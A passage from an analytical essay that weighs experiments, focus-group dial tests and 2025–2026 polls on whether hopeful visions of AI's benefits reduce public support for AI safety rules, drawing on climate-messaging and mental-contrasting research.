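Brodeur and colleagues' figures are less definite than their paper's summary, where they write that positive messages led to lower support for regulation. The margin of error around the 4.2-point drop runs from a drop of nearly 10 points to a rise of about 1. If the positive messages had no effect, chance alone would produce a drop at least this large about 7% of the time, and researchers usually want that figure to be under 5%. The drop is roughly 0.08 standard deviations. They had planned their sample to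 detect effects of 0.2, so they could easily have missed a real effect this small.

The contrast between good and bad news is much clearer. People who read the good news were almost 10 points less favorable to regulation than people who read the bad news, a gap that chance would very rarely produce. So what people hear about AI affects how much regulation they want, but it isn't certain that the good news contributed to the gap. People who read the good news still averaged about 37, well on the side of stricter rules.

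Good news had a far larger effect on subsidies. Brodeur and colleagues point out that this is partly because the article and the subsidy were both about energy in buildings. Readers had also just learned that AI would save much more energy with the help of government policy. If promises of cures worked the same way, they might do little to turn people against safety rules but persuade them to support spending public money on building AI faster, which critics of abundance visions would also object to.

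The experiment also told half the readers of each message that it came from a scientific study, and the other half that it came from a news article. Good news lowered support for regulation by 6.0 points when journalists were the source and by 2.5 points when scientists were. Only the first drop is statistically significant, but chance could easily explain the difference between the two drops. The messenger detectably affected only one outcome in the experiment, the appeal of AI-enabled fridges. Neither messenger was selling AI, so this doesn't show that people would react the same way to the head of an AI company.

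The result may not apply to rules meant to prevent catastrophe, because the message and the rule in this experiment were about the same problem. Learning that AI saves energy is a sensible reason to think AI companies need fewer environmental rules, but a cure for Alzheimer's is no reason to think AI will stay under human control. A closer parallel to the experiment would be a message that AI makes catastrophe less likely, for instance by finding weaknesses in computer systems before attackers do.

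The last row of the table also suggests that good news about one subject has little effect on people's views of others. Reading that AI could help the climate barely changed what people expected it to do for humanity, whereas bad news about electricity made them noticeably more pessimistic. However, people who read the good news about buildings also became more interested in paying for a chatbot.

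### Health, jobs and schools

In May 2024, other researchers tested promises closer to those in an abundance vision on Americans. One group of 829 read a mock news article of about 400 words on how AI would improve medical diagnosis, make work more efficient, improve public safety and tailor lessons to each student. Another group of 877 read an article of similar length about AI's dangers in the same areas. A control group of 1,330 read only a one-sentence definition of AI.

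Readers of the article about benefits expected AI's effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life to be 0.40 points better, on a seven-point scale, than the control group did. They were also more in favor of developing AI further. But they thought it no less important for the federal government to regulate AI, although the researchers had predicted otherwise. They were not detectably less likely to agree that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI, which is a rough measure of willingness to wait.

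Readers of the article about dangers rated regulation 0.21 points more important and agreed 0.31 points more strongly that scientists should understand the problems first.

This is the best evidence against the critics' claim about rules, because the message made people more hopeful without making them less interested in regulation. But with groups of this size, an experiment can usually detect only effects of about an eighth of a standard deviation or more. The drop in the climate experiment was smaller than that, so both results are consistent with good news lowering support for rules very slightly or not at all.

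The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article, so this rule removed no one from it. People in the article groups may therefore have been more patient on average than those in the control group, a difference that random assignment should prevent. Comparing the two article groups avoids most of this problem, but it can't show whether the promises or the warnings caused any difference.

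### A hopeful politician

For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. In October and November 2024, they showed some participants a short statement by an invented politician about AI and automation. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to keep the country at the cutting edge. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer and worse jobs, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced version, the politician called the future uncertain, described both possibilities, and promised both kinds of policy. The control group saw no statement.

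In the control group, 64% said politicians should intervene on AI and automation. The optimistic statement lowered that share by 2.6 percentage points, and the pessimistic one raised it by 6.7. The sample was large enough that both changes are statistically significant. The 2.6-point drop is small, but it is the clearest evidence that an optimistic message can reduce demand for government action.

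Participants may also have understood "intervene" differently, since it could mean restricting AI or subsidizing it. When they chose from a list of nine policies, those who had read the optimistic statement were slightly more likely than the control group to choose stronger regulation or breaking up big technology companies, although that result was only borderline statistically significant. They were also more likely to choose tax credits for innovation. So some people may have become less supportive of government intervention in general while still supporting particular rules.

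The optimistic statement also included a policy promise, so a reader might want less intervention either because the future sounded good or because a politician had recommended promoting the technology. To tell these reasons apart, researchers would have to show some people the forecast without the promise.

The balanced statement is the closest existing test of Amodei's habit of putting promises and warnings in the same essay. It raised demand for intervention by 4.0 points. An audience that hears both sides may therefore want more government action than one that hears nothing, though perhaps less than one that hears only the warning. However, the warnings were about jobs, and people can picture losing a job more easily than losing control of AI.

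Battiston and colleagues also asked participants whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the three statements. In the control group, 45% were willing to sign one. The optimistic statement lowered this by 3 percentage points, mostly because fewer people were willing to sign the pessimistic petition. The balanced statement lowered it by 3.5 points, but mostly by reducing willingness to sign the optimistic petition. Only the first of these drops suggests less support for protecting workers. Stated willingness was also a poor guide to behavior, since only about 3% of the whole sample went on to sign.

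About two months later, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining differences between the groups in the policies they wanted. If the groups were roughly equal in size, each had about 750 people, too few to detect a 2.6-point effect reliably. The effect of the optimistic statement may have faded, as the effects of single messages often do, or it may have persisted but been too small to detect.

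### People who already see AI as an opportunity

A long campaign might matter more than one article if years of good news led people who are unsure about AI to see it as an opportunity. We could guess at the consequences by looking at what hopeful people want now. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* reports answers from 14,239 people in seven countries, collected in December 2025.

Each participant compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing or in war. To measure how each feature affected people's choices, researchers randomly varied whether a proposal aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. People picked safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage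 points. Who wrote the rules, and whether they were international, mattered only about a quarter as much.

The preference for safety was substantially stronger among people who saw AI as a risk than among those who saw it as an opportunity. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* charts the two groups' choices but doesn't give the size of the gap in either group. By country, the gap was 22 points in the United Kingdom, 21 in Germany, 17 in the United States, 14 in South Africa and 9 in Brazil. The gaps of 3 points in India and 1 point in China were not statistically significant.

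China is the most interesting case, because its participants were the most likely to see AI as an opportunity. They had the weakest preference for safety over innovation, but they also agreed more strongly than people in any other country that AI requires regulation. Their average was 5.6 on a seven-point scale. Wanting rules is different from wanting rules whose main purpose is safety, and hope may go with the first but not the second. (China differs from the other countries in many other ways, of course.)

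The same pattern appears among individuals, but it is weaker. After adjusting for country, age, education and several other traits, people who saw AI as a risk supported regulation 0.63 points more than people who saw it as an opportunity. But support was lowest among people who saw AI as neither, at 0.21 points below those who saw it as an opportunity. Across the whole sample, the correlation between seeing AI as a risk and wanting regulation was only 0.11.

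This survey compared people who already held different views, so it can't show what effect a message would have. Hopeful people may know more about AI, for example, and people who knew more about AI were also more supportive of regulation. Still, the pattern makes it doubtful that a more hopeful public would stop wanting rules. More plausibly, it would want rules that interfere less with progress.

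Hearing about benefits could matter most among people with influence. Participants with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job had a weaker preference for safety than participants with none of these, by 8.5 points, though they more strongly preferred that governments write the rules. If politicians and executives resemble them, a speech about cures from AI might reach an audience that already gives safety less priority than the public does.

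### Messages tested for campaigns

Campaigners often run a different kind of test to choose a message. They play or show people several messages and ask which is most convincing. In a dial test, listeners turn a dial up or down as a recording plays, which shows when they warm to an argument or lose patience with it.

In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played scripts to focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), participants didn't believe the "techno-optimistic" script's claims about health, longevity, food and the economy. They also doubted that AI would solve its own energy problem or be an endlessly patient tutor for children. This result is reassuring about the critics' fears, since people who don't believe a promise have little reason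 to give up safety rules for it. But it is also awkward for Amodei, because they have equally little reason to work on alignment for its sake.

*UK Compass*, produced by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights with data that YouGov collected in December 2025, tested five recorded messages on a sample equivalent to 2,774 British adults. One called for Britain to lead the world in trusted AI through a flexible, pro-innovation approach with clear rules based on risk. Ten seconds in, listeners rated it 62.5 out of 100 for persuasiveness, the highest of the five. When they rated the messages again after some thought, its score rose to 67.1, but it ranked last. A message about protecting artists' copyright came first, at 75.4.

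Listeners' average rating of the hopeful message fell by less than two points on reflection, from 68.7 on the dial at the end of the recording, though the two scores come from different kinds of rating. The report's summary overstates this change by describing hopeful messages without a named actor or a concrete plan as having "collapsed on reflection". Opinions did spread further apart. Ratings rose from 65 to 75 among the people keenest on markets and technology, and fell from 64 to 61 among the most alarmed group. Conservative voters gave the message 71.5 and Green voters 59.3. A hopeful message may therefore divide the public more once people have thought about it, even if its average appeal hardly changes.

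Warnings about distant catastrophe also did poorly. In the British test, a message about keeping AI under human control started lowest on the dial, at 53.9, and finished lowest, at 66.1. In the United States, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025) repeatedly showed 1,063 people four short warnings at a time from a set of 18, and asked which would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Warnings about jobs and children did best, and warnings about human extinction did worst.

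This kind of ranking shows only how the 18 warnings compare with one another, so even the one that came last could still be highly motivating. Trippenbach and colleagues included no message about benefits and no control group, so their results can't show whether such a message would have done better or worse than the weakest warning.

Engagious found that a real example could make the message about catastrophe more convincing. In July its script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which conservatives found unconvincing. In August the script instead described the Hugging Face incident, which most participants hadn't heard of, and future dangers no longer struck them as far-fetched. But the firm had also changed other parts of the script, including an argument about how AI affects people and an admission that the dangers sound like science fiction. The example probably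 helped, but a comparison between two rounds of focus groups can't show how much.

In the first round, Engagious' participants backed six measures, such as a duty to report worrying incidents and an emergency switch to turn AI off, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. This may be the most useful finding for this debate, because if it holds more widely, a benefit message could lower someone's fear of AI without lowering her support for an off switch. Conservatives also liked these measures better than "more regulation" in the abstract, much as some of Battiston and colleagues' participants rejected intervention but still chose specific rules.

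The British test supports the same conclusion. An efficacy message proposed giving the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI models, independence and legal powers to test, audit and switch off unsafe systems. Every group's rating rose by 11 to 18 points during the 12 seconds when listeners heard the proposal. The message ended with a considered score of 72.7, higher than both the hopeful message and the warning about losing control.

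The reliability of these tests depends partly on their size. The British sample has a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points, and Trippenbach and colleagues' participants saw each warning about 3,500 times in total, so chance is unlikely to explain the broad rankings in either. Engagious' document doesn't include the number of participants or the client's name. If 40 people took part and 60% of them liked a script, the margin of error would be about 15 points. Even that figure assumes a random sample of people who answer separately, but people in a focus group hear one another and often come to agree.

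The testers' aims may also have affected the results. Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, and his co-authors come from there, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. Their paper argues for mobilizing the public to demand policies that reduce AI's risks. *UK Compass* advises politicians to back an independent regulator, and Engagious calls the optimistic script the "opposition" one. People with these aims have a strong reason to find out which pro-safety message works best, but less reason to write the most appealing promise of AI's benefits. Engagious itself says the optimistic script contained many weak arguments, and someone as practiced as Amodei might have written a better one.

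These tests measured how persuasive a message was, not whether it changed support for rules. A listener can find a speech about cures persuasive and still want the same regulation.

### Messages still untested

Researchers have compared messages about AI's benefits with warnings and with no message, and they have tested one message that combined benefits and warnings. They don't appear to have compared a conditional vision of AI's benefits with an unconditional one, although much of the argument between Amodei and his critics depends on that difference.

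Some existing messages come close to presenting AI's benefits as dependent on safety rules. In the climate experiment, readers learned that AI would save much more energy if governments adopted certain policies. But those policies were about energy rather than AI safety, and nobody read a version without them. The hopeful British message mentioned rules, but as one of several attractive features rather than a condition for the benefits.

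The missing experiment would be simple to run. It could use the same three groups that could show whether readers absorb the premise about alignment: one reads only about AI's benefits, one also reads that they depend on solving alignment, and a control group reads about something else. Researchers would then ask everyone how much they support safety rules. Critics should expect people who read only about the benefits to support the rules less than the control group does, and defenders of conditional visions should expect people who also read the condition to support them more. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would require about 4,800 people in all, fewer than half as many as Battiston and colleagues recruited.

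The researchers should ask separately about alignment funding, compulsory testing and a one-year pause, because a message that presents AI's benefits as conditional on safety might raise support for funding and testing but lower it for a pause.

Other gaps would take more work to fill. Experiments have so far mixed optimistic messages with promises of particular benefits or policies, so the effect of optimism alone on support for rules is unknown. The experiments on rules also attributed their messages to scientists, journalists or an invented politician, while the public often hears about cures from people who run AI companies. The rules they covered concerned energy, jobs, policing, war or regulation in general. To study cures and catastrophe, researchers would have to ask participants whether the government should be able to stop a company from training a dangerous model, even if that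 model might also find a cure.

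## Whether hope leads people to act or to relax

Amodei's claim that fear is not enough is about what makes people act, so experiments that measure support for rules only partly test it.

The AI study that comes closest compared fear with hope. For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, a researcher randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a different article about AI, and the fourth was a control group. All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if people misused them or lost control of them. The fear article covered only these dangers, the hope article emphasized promising work to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

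The hope article was an efficacy message that said people could reduce the danger. It did not promise benefits from AI, such as cures for diseases. The experiment can therefore show whether a warning works better with a solution attached, but not what effect a vision of AI-driven abundance has.

The fear article raised readers' estimates of the risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. On a seven-point scale, 2% of the control group gave AI's threat to human existence the highest rating, compared with 9% of those who read the fear article.

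Support for regulation followed a different pattern. Readers of all three articles were more in favor than the control group of having a federal agency regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. Support was highest after the hope article, but chance could explain the differences among the three. With about 300 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.23 standard deviations or more. The hope article seems to have made up for being less frightening by being more credible and by convincing readers that regulation would work.

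The fear article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Support rose with readers' fear and fell with their hope. Hopeful readers' lower support is reasonable, since a pause is less necessary if researchers are making progress against the danger. But this means good news about safety work could somewhat reduce support for the strictest measures without reducing support for a regulator.

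People who read either the fear article or the hope article were slightly more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information about AI's risks and talk to others about them. The experiment didn't measure whether they did.

The researcher, who had never run a study like this before, asked readers to treat the results with caution. The study tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and the statistical analysis was somewhat messy. It also used only one article for each emotion, so another difference between the articles might explain the results. The findings about feelings are the weakest because the researcher randomly assigned articles, not emotions, and people who already wanted a pause may be easier to frighten.

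### Pleasant fantasies

Psychologists have studied how imagining a good future affects motivation, though mostly with personal goals. Oettingen (2012), in *Future thought and behaviour change*, distinguishes expecting success (judging it likely) from fantasizing about it (imagining it). A person can enjoy a fantasy however unlikely it is.

In one of her studies, women starting a weight-loss program said how likely they were to reach their target. They also completed several stories, including one about meeting an old friend after the program and one about finding leftover doughnuts at work. Women who expected to succeed lost 26 pounds more, on average, than women who didn't. But women who pictured themselves dazzling the friend and easily resisting the doughnuts lost 24 pounds less than women who pictured disappointment and a struggle.

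Oettingen and a colleague found the same split among patients about to have a hip replaced. Two weeks after surgery, those with high expectations could move the joint further and climb more stairs, while those with rosy fantasies did worse on both. University graduates who had mostly pleasant fantasies about finding a job had sent out fewer applications and received fewer offers two years later.

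Oettingen thinks people who fantasize about success enjoy some of it in advance, so they relax as if they had already achieved it. These studies can't establish that, because people who fantasize this way may differ in other ways from those who don't. The links are also stronger after adjusting for expectations. The correlation between the graduates' fantasies and their job offers was −0.39 with the adjustment and −0.26 without it. For salary, it was −0.29 with the adjustment and −0.19 without it, and the unadjusted figure could be due to chance.

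In *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy*, Kappes and Oettingen (2011) asked 164 female students to imagine wearing beautiful high-heeled shoes. They randomly assigned about half to imagine how much everyone admired them, and the rest to question whether the shoes were really so wonderful. Systolic blood pressure, which tends to rise when people prepare for effort, fell by 1.7 millimeters of mercury in the first group and rose by 0.2 in the second. The difference is small, and fantasies about shoes are very different from hopes about politics.

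In another of their experiments, students who imagined an ideal week ahead felt less energetic than students who just imagined the week, and seven days later they reported coping less well with it. But nine of the 49 students didn't return for the second session, six of them from the ideal-week group, so the later result is shaky.

### Small favors and large ones

Charity is a closer parallel to AI safety, because donors help to solve a problem that isn't only their own. In *Positive fantasies dampen charitable giving when many resources are demanded* (Kappes, Sharma and Oettingen, 2013), students read about people in Sierra Leone who had no pain medication. Some then imagined the best thing about the crisis being over, as vividly as they could. In the first experiment, the comparison group also pictured the crisis as over, but described it factually. In the second, the comparison group did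 an unrelated task.

| Request | After an idealized fantasy | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Donate $1 | 75% agreed | 55% agreed |
| Donate $25 | 5% agreed | 29% agreed |
| Volunteer weekly for a charity that had made much progress | 0.56 hours | 0.58 hours |
| Volunteer weekly for a charity that had made little progress | 0.06 hours | 0.64 hours |

The fantasy made people less willing to do something demanding, but not less willing to do something easy. The apparent rise for the $1 donation could be chance. The groups in the first experiment had only about 20 students each, so the gap in the $25 row is roughly one person versus six. In the second experiment, the difference between the two kinds of request narrowly missed statistical significance. But Kappes and colleagues then found the same pattern among 172 American adults after Hurricane Irene, when they asked for either five minutes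 or an hour of help. People who had fantasized about the crisis being resolved were more likely to find the longer request too demanding.

If visions of abundance work in the same way, they could do harm that campaigners aren't looking for. Signing a petition is a small commitment, like giving $1, while accepting higher taxes for alignment research or a year's delay in a cure is a larger one, more like giving $25. A speech about cures might leave the number of signatures unchanged and still make people less willing to give anything up.

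The first experiment also suggests a way to avoid this. Both groups imagined that people had received their medicine, so idealizing that success, rather than just imagining it, apparently reduced the donations. A sober account of what AI might do for Alzheimer's patients may therefore be safer than a glowing one. Amodei says he dislikes grandiosity because of how it sounds, and the experiment's result would be another reason to avoid it.

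### Putting the obstacle after the dream

Oettingen still recommends picturing a desired future, but then picturing the obstacle that stands in the way. She calls this mental contrasting.

In one experiment, college students named their most important wish about a relationship, such as resolving a conflict with a partner, and said how likely it was to come true. One group then wrote alternately about the good things that would follow and the obstacles, starting with a good thing. Other groups wrote only about good things, wrote only about obstacles, or alternated but started with an obstacle.

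Two weeks later, among the students who had thought about a good thing first and then an obstacle (mental contrasting), those who expected to succeed had taken their first difficult steps almost at once, while those who expected to fail had put them off. In the other groups, students took about a week to begin, whatever they expected. Oettingen reports a similar result from a vocational school, where teachers rated students' effort in mathematics without knowing which exercise each student had done. After mental contrasting, students who expected to do well received the highest effort ratings and those who expected to do badly received the lowest.

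A conditional vision of AI has the same structure, since it describes the cure and then the alignment problem that researchers must solve first. The order may matter too. By Oettingen's account, an author who wants readers to act should begin with the good future, though Mowshowitz finds it frustrating that Amodei keeps opening his essays with AI's great potential. The author then has to present the danger as the obstacle to that future, which is hard to do in a separate essay.

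Mental contrasting, however, made the students act on what they already believed about their chances of success without changing those beliefs, so some of them gave up. Similarly, a man who thinks nobody will ever control superintelligence could read that a cure for Alzheimer's depends on controlling it and decide to spend his time on something else. He would also need a truthful efficacy message.

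Most evidence on mental contrasting comes from exercises that people do themselves. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions*, Wang, Wang and Gai (2021) combined 24 results from 15,907 people who had used it together with if-then plans, such as "if I feel tired after work, I'll put on my running shoes anyway." The combination improved progress toward goals by about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was 0.47 when an experimenter worked with participants and 0.28 when they worked from documents. Wang and colleagues warn that the true effects may be smaller, because they found signs that studies with good results were more likely to be published. People who only read an essay, without doing any exercise, would presumably benefit even less.

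Personal goals, such as losing weight, also differ from public ones because they depend on a person's own effort. A citizen who does nothing about AI safety will get the same cures or catastrophe as everyone else.

### Imagining a better society

Research on utopias deals with goals that people share. In *Functions of Utopia*, Fernando, Burden and colleagues (2018) asked some of their 201 American participants to write about their ideal society. They were then more willing than a control group to act for change, for example by volunteering or giving money. They averaged 4.76 on a seven-point scale, against 4.34 in the control group, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. They were also less satisfied with current society, but no more inclined to escape into daydreams.

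In a further experiment with 197 people, imagining an ideal society and then the present one made people more willing to act, but the reverse order didn't. This agrees with Oettingen's findings, except that imagining only the ideal society worked just as well, which is the opposite of what she found for personal wishes. Fernando and colleagues suggest that people who describe an ideal society compare it with the real one without being told to. The groups had about 40 people each, so the experiment could also have missed a real benefit from adding the comparison.

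These results are the best evidence for Amodei's view that people need something to fight for. However, the participants were describing societies they had imagined themselves, presumably with their own complaints in mind, whereas someone who reads an executive's description of the future hasn't chosen what is in it.

Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues used two ready-made utopias in *Greens or space invaders*. One was a city with clean energy, plenty of wildlife and just enough for everyone. The other was very close to an abundance vision, with material wealth for all and computers and robots that satisfied almost every human need. Participants either imagined living in one of these cities or described an ordinary day in their own lives.

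In the first experiment, with 124 participants, the more people liked the green city they imagined, the more motivated they were to change society and the more likely they were to give part of a $1 bonus to an environmental charity. Among people who imagined the high-tech city, liking it made no detectable difference to either. In a second experiment, with 288 participants, people who imagined the green city were more willing than the other two groups to take actions such as signing environmental petitions.

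People who had imagined the green city agreed more strongly that ordinary people could help bring it about, and this belief seemed to explain part of the effect on their concern for the environment. Fernando and colleagues think the high-tech city may fail to motivate people because technology seems to advance whatever they do, and because most people can't help develop it. Amodei's remark that market forces will deliver many of AI's benefits anyway could also fail to motivate readers, since those who believe it have no obvious reason to work toward those benefits.

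The comparison somewhat favored the green utopia over the high-tech city, because the second experiment measured mainly environmental action. The result doesn't support critics of abundance visions either, since people who imagined the high-tech city weren't detectably less willing to act than people who described an ordinary day.

In the first experiment, people also rated the high-tech city lower for qualities such as friendliness and trustworthiness than the control group rated their own ordinary lives. This could affect whether people support such a future. *Collective futures* (Bain, Hornsey and colleagues, 2013) reports eight studies in which 595 people imagined 2050 after some social change, such as legal marijuana or success against climate change. Participants predicted how crime, education, technology and people's characters would differ from today. Only the expectation that people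 would be warmer and more moral was consistently associated with supporting the change.

That finding is a correlation, and people who already favor a change may describe its results too favorably. If the link is causal, promising 10% annual growth is a poor way to motivate people to work for a good future. Amodei's example of saving children from a preventable disease would be better, especially if he described the people who would save them.

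### Hope and fear about the climate

Climate researchers have argued about hope for much longer than AI researchers have. Troy (2025), in *Can you picture it*, describes the debate as still active. Some scholars warn that frightening messages make people feel helpless, while others worry that people become complacent without a sense of threat.

Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, gave 431 people an optimistic, a pessimistic or a neutral message about progress in cutting carbon emissions. The good news was that global emissions had stopped growing in 2014 for the first time in 40 years. People who read the optimistic message felt less at risk and less distressed than those who read the pessimistic one, and were less motivated to help as a result. The optimistic message also did not make people feel more capable of solving the problem, although that was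 the main reason for expecting it to work.

The good news was compared with bad news, so part of the gap may exist because the pessimistic message motivated people. The good news was also about the danger itself, so its counterpart in AI would be a report that alignment research was going well, not a promise that AI will cure cancer.

Hope about the climate can also mean several things. Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024) describes a survey that divided both hope and doubt into helpful and unhelpful kinds. Researchers asked people which statements they agreed with, and then how likely they were to contact officials, sign petitions or support policies such as limits on carbon emissions.

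| Attitude | Typical belief | People who held it were |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive hope | Humanity will rise to the occasion | More willing to act |
| False hope | Nature will take care of the problem | Less willing to act |
| Constructive doubt | Most people won't do their part | More willing to act |
| Fatalistic doubt | Humans can't affect the climate | Less willing to act |

Whether people were hopeful or doubtful mattered less than whether they thought there was anything for them to do. Action seems unnecessary to people with false hope and useless to people with fatalistic doubt. People could have similar attitudes to AI. "The companies will sort it out before it matters" is false hope, and "companies won't be careful unless somebody makes them" is constructive doubt. But a survey can't show that these beliefs cause people to act, since committed activists may come to hold them because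 of their activism.

Different kinds of fear may also have opposite effects. Gradidge and colleagues (2026), in *Climate policy support is linked to emotions*, measured the passing emotions of 418 people in Britain. Those who felt fearful supported climate policies more, while those who felt dread supported them less. The researchers describe dread as overwhelming fear with a sense of inevitability, and suggest that it leaves people feeling powerless. The study is only suggestive, because it measured moods people happened to be in rather than their reactions to a message.

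Experiments have also found that some audiences resist frightening messages. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, researchers at Berkeley found that dire warnings could make people less willing to reduce their carbon footprint. People most committed to seeing the world as stable and fair were the most inclined to deny the problem. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that people resist warnings about AI in a similar way. They argue that extinction warnings haven't produced lasting mobilization partly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths.

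### One message written two ways

Most of this evidence fits the view that people act only when they want an outcome, believe it isn't assured, and believe their actions could make a difference.

Suppose a woman values a cure for Alzheimer's at 100 units. She thinks there is a 95% chance that AI will deliver it safely if people like her do nothing, and a 95.1% chance if they campaign for safety testing. Campaigning then adds 0.1 units of expected value. If she instead thinks the chance is 40% without a campaign and 50% with one, campaigning adds 10 units. Doubling the value of the cure doubles both gains, but a gain of 0.2 units would still hardly justify an evening of campaigning. A benefit message raises the value she places on the cure. An efficacy message widens the gap between the two chances, and an optimism message can shrink it by suggesting that the cure is already on its way.

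This account doesn't explain everything. People who imagined an ideal society became more willing to act even when nobody mentioned an obstacle, and the Oxford fear article raised support for regulation without offering a solution. Nor has anyone in these studies tested the whole account on AI. But it gives definite predictions about real messages. Here is an invented one:

> AI is on course to end Alzheimer's disease within ten years. Laboratories are moving faster every month, and their safety teams are keeping pace. Imagine your parents knowing your name for the rest of their lives.

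This message combines a promised benefit with optimism about safety. The benefit is something most people want very badly, and the message is warmer than a forecast of economic growth. But it gives readers nothing to do, and it encourages the kind of idealized picture that reduced costly donations. Readers might happily share it with friends, but they would have less reason to accept a slower cure for the sake of safety, because they have been told that safety is keeping pace.

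The same promise could go like this:

> AI could end Alzheimer's disease within ten years. But first we have to know that systems powerful enough to do it will follow our instructions, and nobody can yet be sure of that. Outside testers could catch many dangerous faults before release. You can call your representative before Congress votes next month on whether to require this testing.

The text now describes the good future first, then the obstacle, then a measure that ordinary people can influence. If the psychological research applies here, more readers should make the call. The sentence about testers is especially important because, without it, a reader who thinks control is hopeless would have a new reason to give up. It should also say "many" rather than "all", or it becomes another reassurance.

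Even the second version could disappoint some safety advocates, because a reader who learns that testers can catch many faults may see no need for a pause. Psychologists can't settle whether that is a loss, because it depends on whether testing would be enough.

### Where the climate comparison fails

AI differs from climate change in ways that could make these predictions wrong. Scientists can measure the world's emissions, so a reader can check a claim of progress. Alignment has no such measure, and much of the news about it comes from companies that readers may distrust, so good news could have less effect on whether people act or relax.

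People can also help the climate in their daily lives, for example by driving less or insulating a house. These small actions may help them feel that they have a part to play. For AI, the options are mostly political, unless someone is willing to change careers. Mindwise's *Does it help to hope (in the context of climate change)?* argues that communicators should look beyond hope and help people solve problems by acting together. That advice may be even more important for AI, because people can do so little about it alone.

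People have also had longer to form opinions about climate change. Participants in Gradidge and colleagues' study averaged 339 out of 400 for belief in climate change, so most had already made up their minds. Many people have thought less about losing control of AI, so a message might change their views more easily, in either direction.

The most important difference between hope about climate and hope about AI is where the benefits come from. Cutting emissions is how we get a stable climate, so hoping for one gives people no reason to oppose the cuts. But a pause in AI development would delay the cures people hope for, so hope can lead them to oppose it even when they fully understand the danger.

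## Public opinion and policy since 2023

Americans have heard many promises about AI since 2023. Amodei published his vision of AI curing diseases in October 2024, AI companies spent hundreds of millions of dollars on television advertising in 2025, and that summer the White House promised a golden age. Over the same years, governments moved from holding a summit on AI safety to treating safety rules as an obstacle, then partly reversed course. Critics of abundance visions can cite governments' shift in 2025 toward emphasizing AI's opportunities, and defenders can cite a public that believes AI will bring cures and still wants rules, but in both cases the evidence is weaker than it seems.

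### Expecting cures and wanting rules

According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 57% of US citizens surveyed in early 2026 already expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research. But only 17% expected its effect on the country over the next ten years to be positive, while 42% expected it to be negative. Sixty-five percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8% said it had done too much.

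Many people must therefore both expect medical gains and want more rules. The 57% and the 65% add up to 122%, so at least 22% of the public gave both answers, and the true share is probably higher. By similar arithmetic, roughly 40% or more expected medical gains but didn't expect AI to be good for the country overall. Far fewer people expected the other main part of an abundance vision, fast economic growth. Only 19% thought AI would have a positive effect on the economy.

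These results are evidence against the idea that people stop caring about rules once they believe in AI's benefits. They don't rule out a smaller effect, since perhaps 70% would have wanted more regulation if nobody had promised them a cure. They also don't confirm Amodei's belief that hope makes people want safety. Someone might want rules because of jobs or electricity bills and regard the cures as a separate matter.

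If optimism makes people complacent, the effect should be clearest among the 7% who expected AI's impact on the country to be very positive. In that group, which had only about 90 people and a margin of error of around 10 points, 43% wanted more regulation and 53% thought the current level was about right. Almost none wanted less, but a public satisfied with the current rules would still make new ones harder to pass.

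Distrust probably explains part of the demand for rules. A Quinnipiac University poll in September 2026 found that 74% of Americans didn't trust the leaders of AI companies, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). In a July poll by Verasight, 43% said that regulations drafted by the industry are designed mainly to benefit the companies, and 9% said they are designed mainly to protect the public (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026). Someone who expects AI to produce a cure but doesn't trust the people building it has good reason to want independent oversight.

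Support for AI rules shrinks somewhat as the rules become stricter. Gallup found that 97% of Americans want some rules for AI safety and security. In Verasight's poll, 89% backed independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and 80% backed federal power to block a risky one. *The AI Safety Majority*, from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, reports that voters choosing between two policies at a time preferred compulsory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. The poll described the standards as preventing AI from creating bioweapons or escaping human control, goals few people would oppose.

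Nearly eight in ten people in the Quinnipiac poll favored "slowing or stopping" AI development to understand the risks better. Judging by the AI Policy Institute's result, most of them would probably choose slowing over stopping.

Other pollsters have offered people a benefit as a reason to regulate less. In August 2026, 59% of Americans said the government should regulate AI strictly because of its risks, and 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation (Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*). Half were worried about AI, including many who used it every day. Familiarity hasn't reassured people much. The Pew Research Center (2026) found that chatbot use had risen substantially since 2024, while majorities thought AI was advancing too quickly. However, "innovation" is an abstract benefit, and none of these pollsters asked people to choose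 between a safety rule and a cure for a family member's disease.

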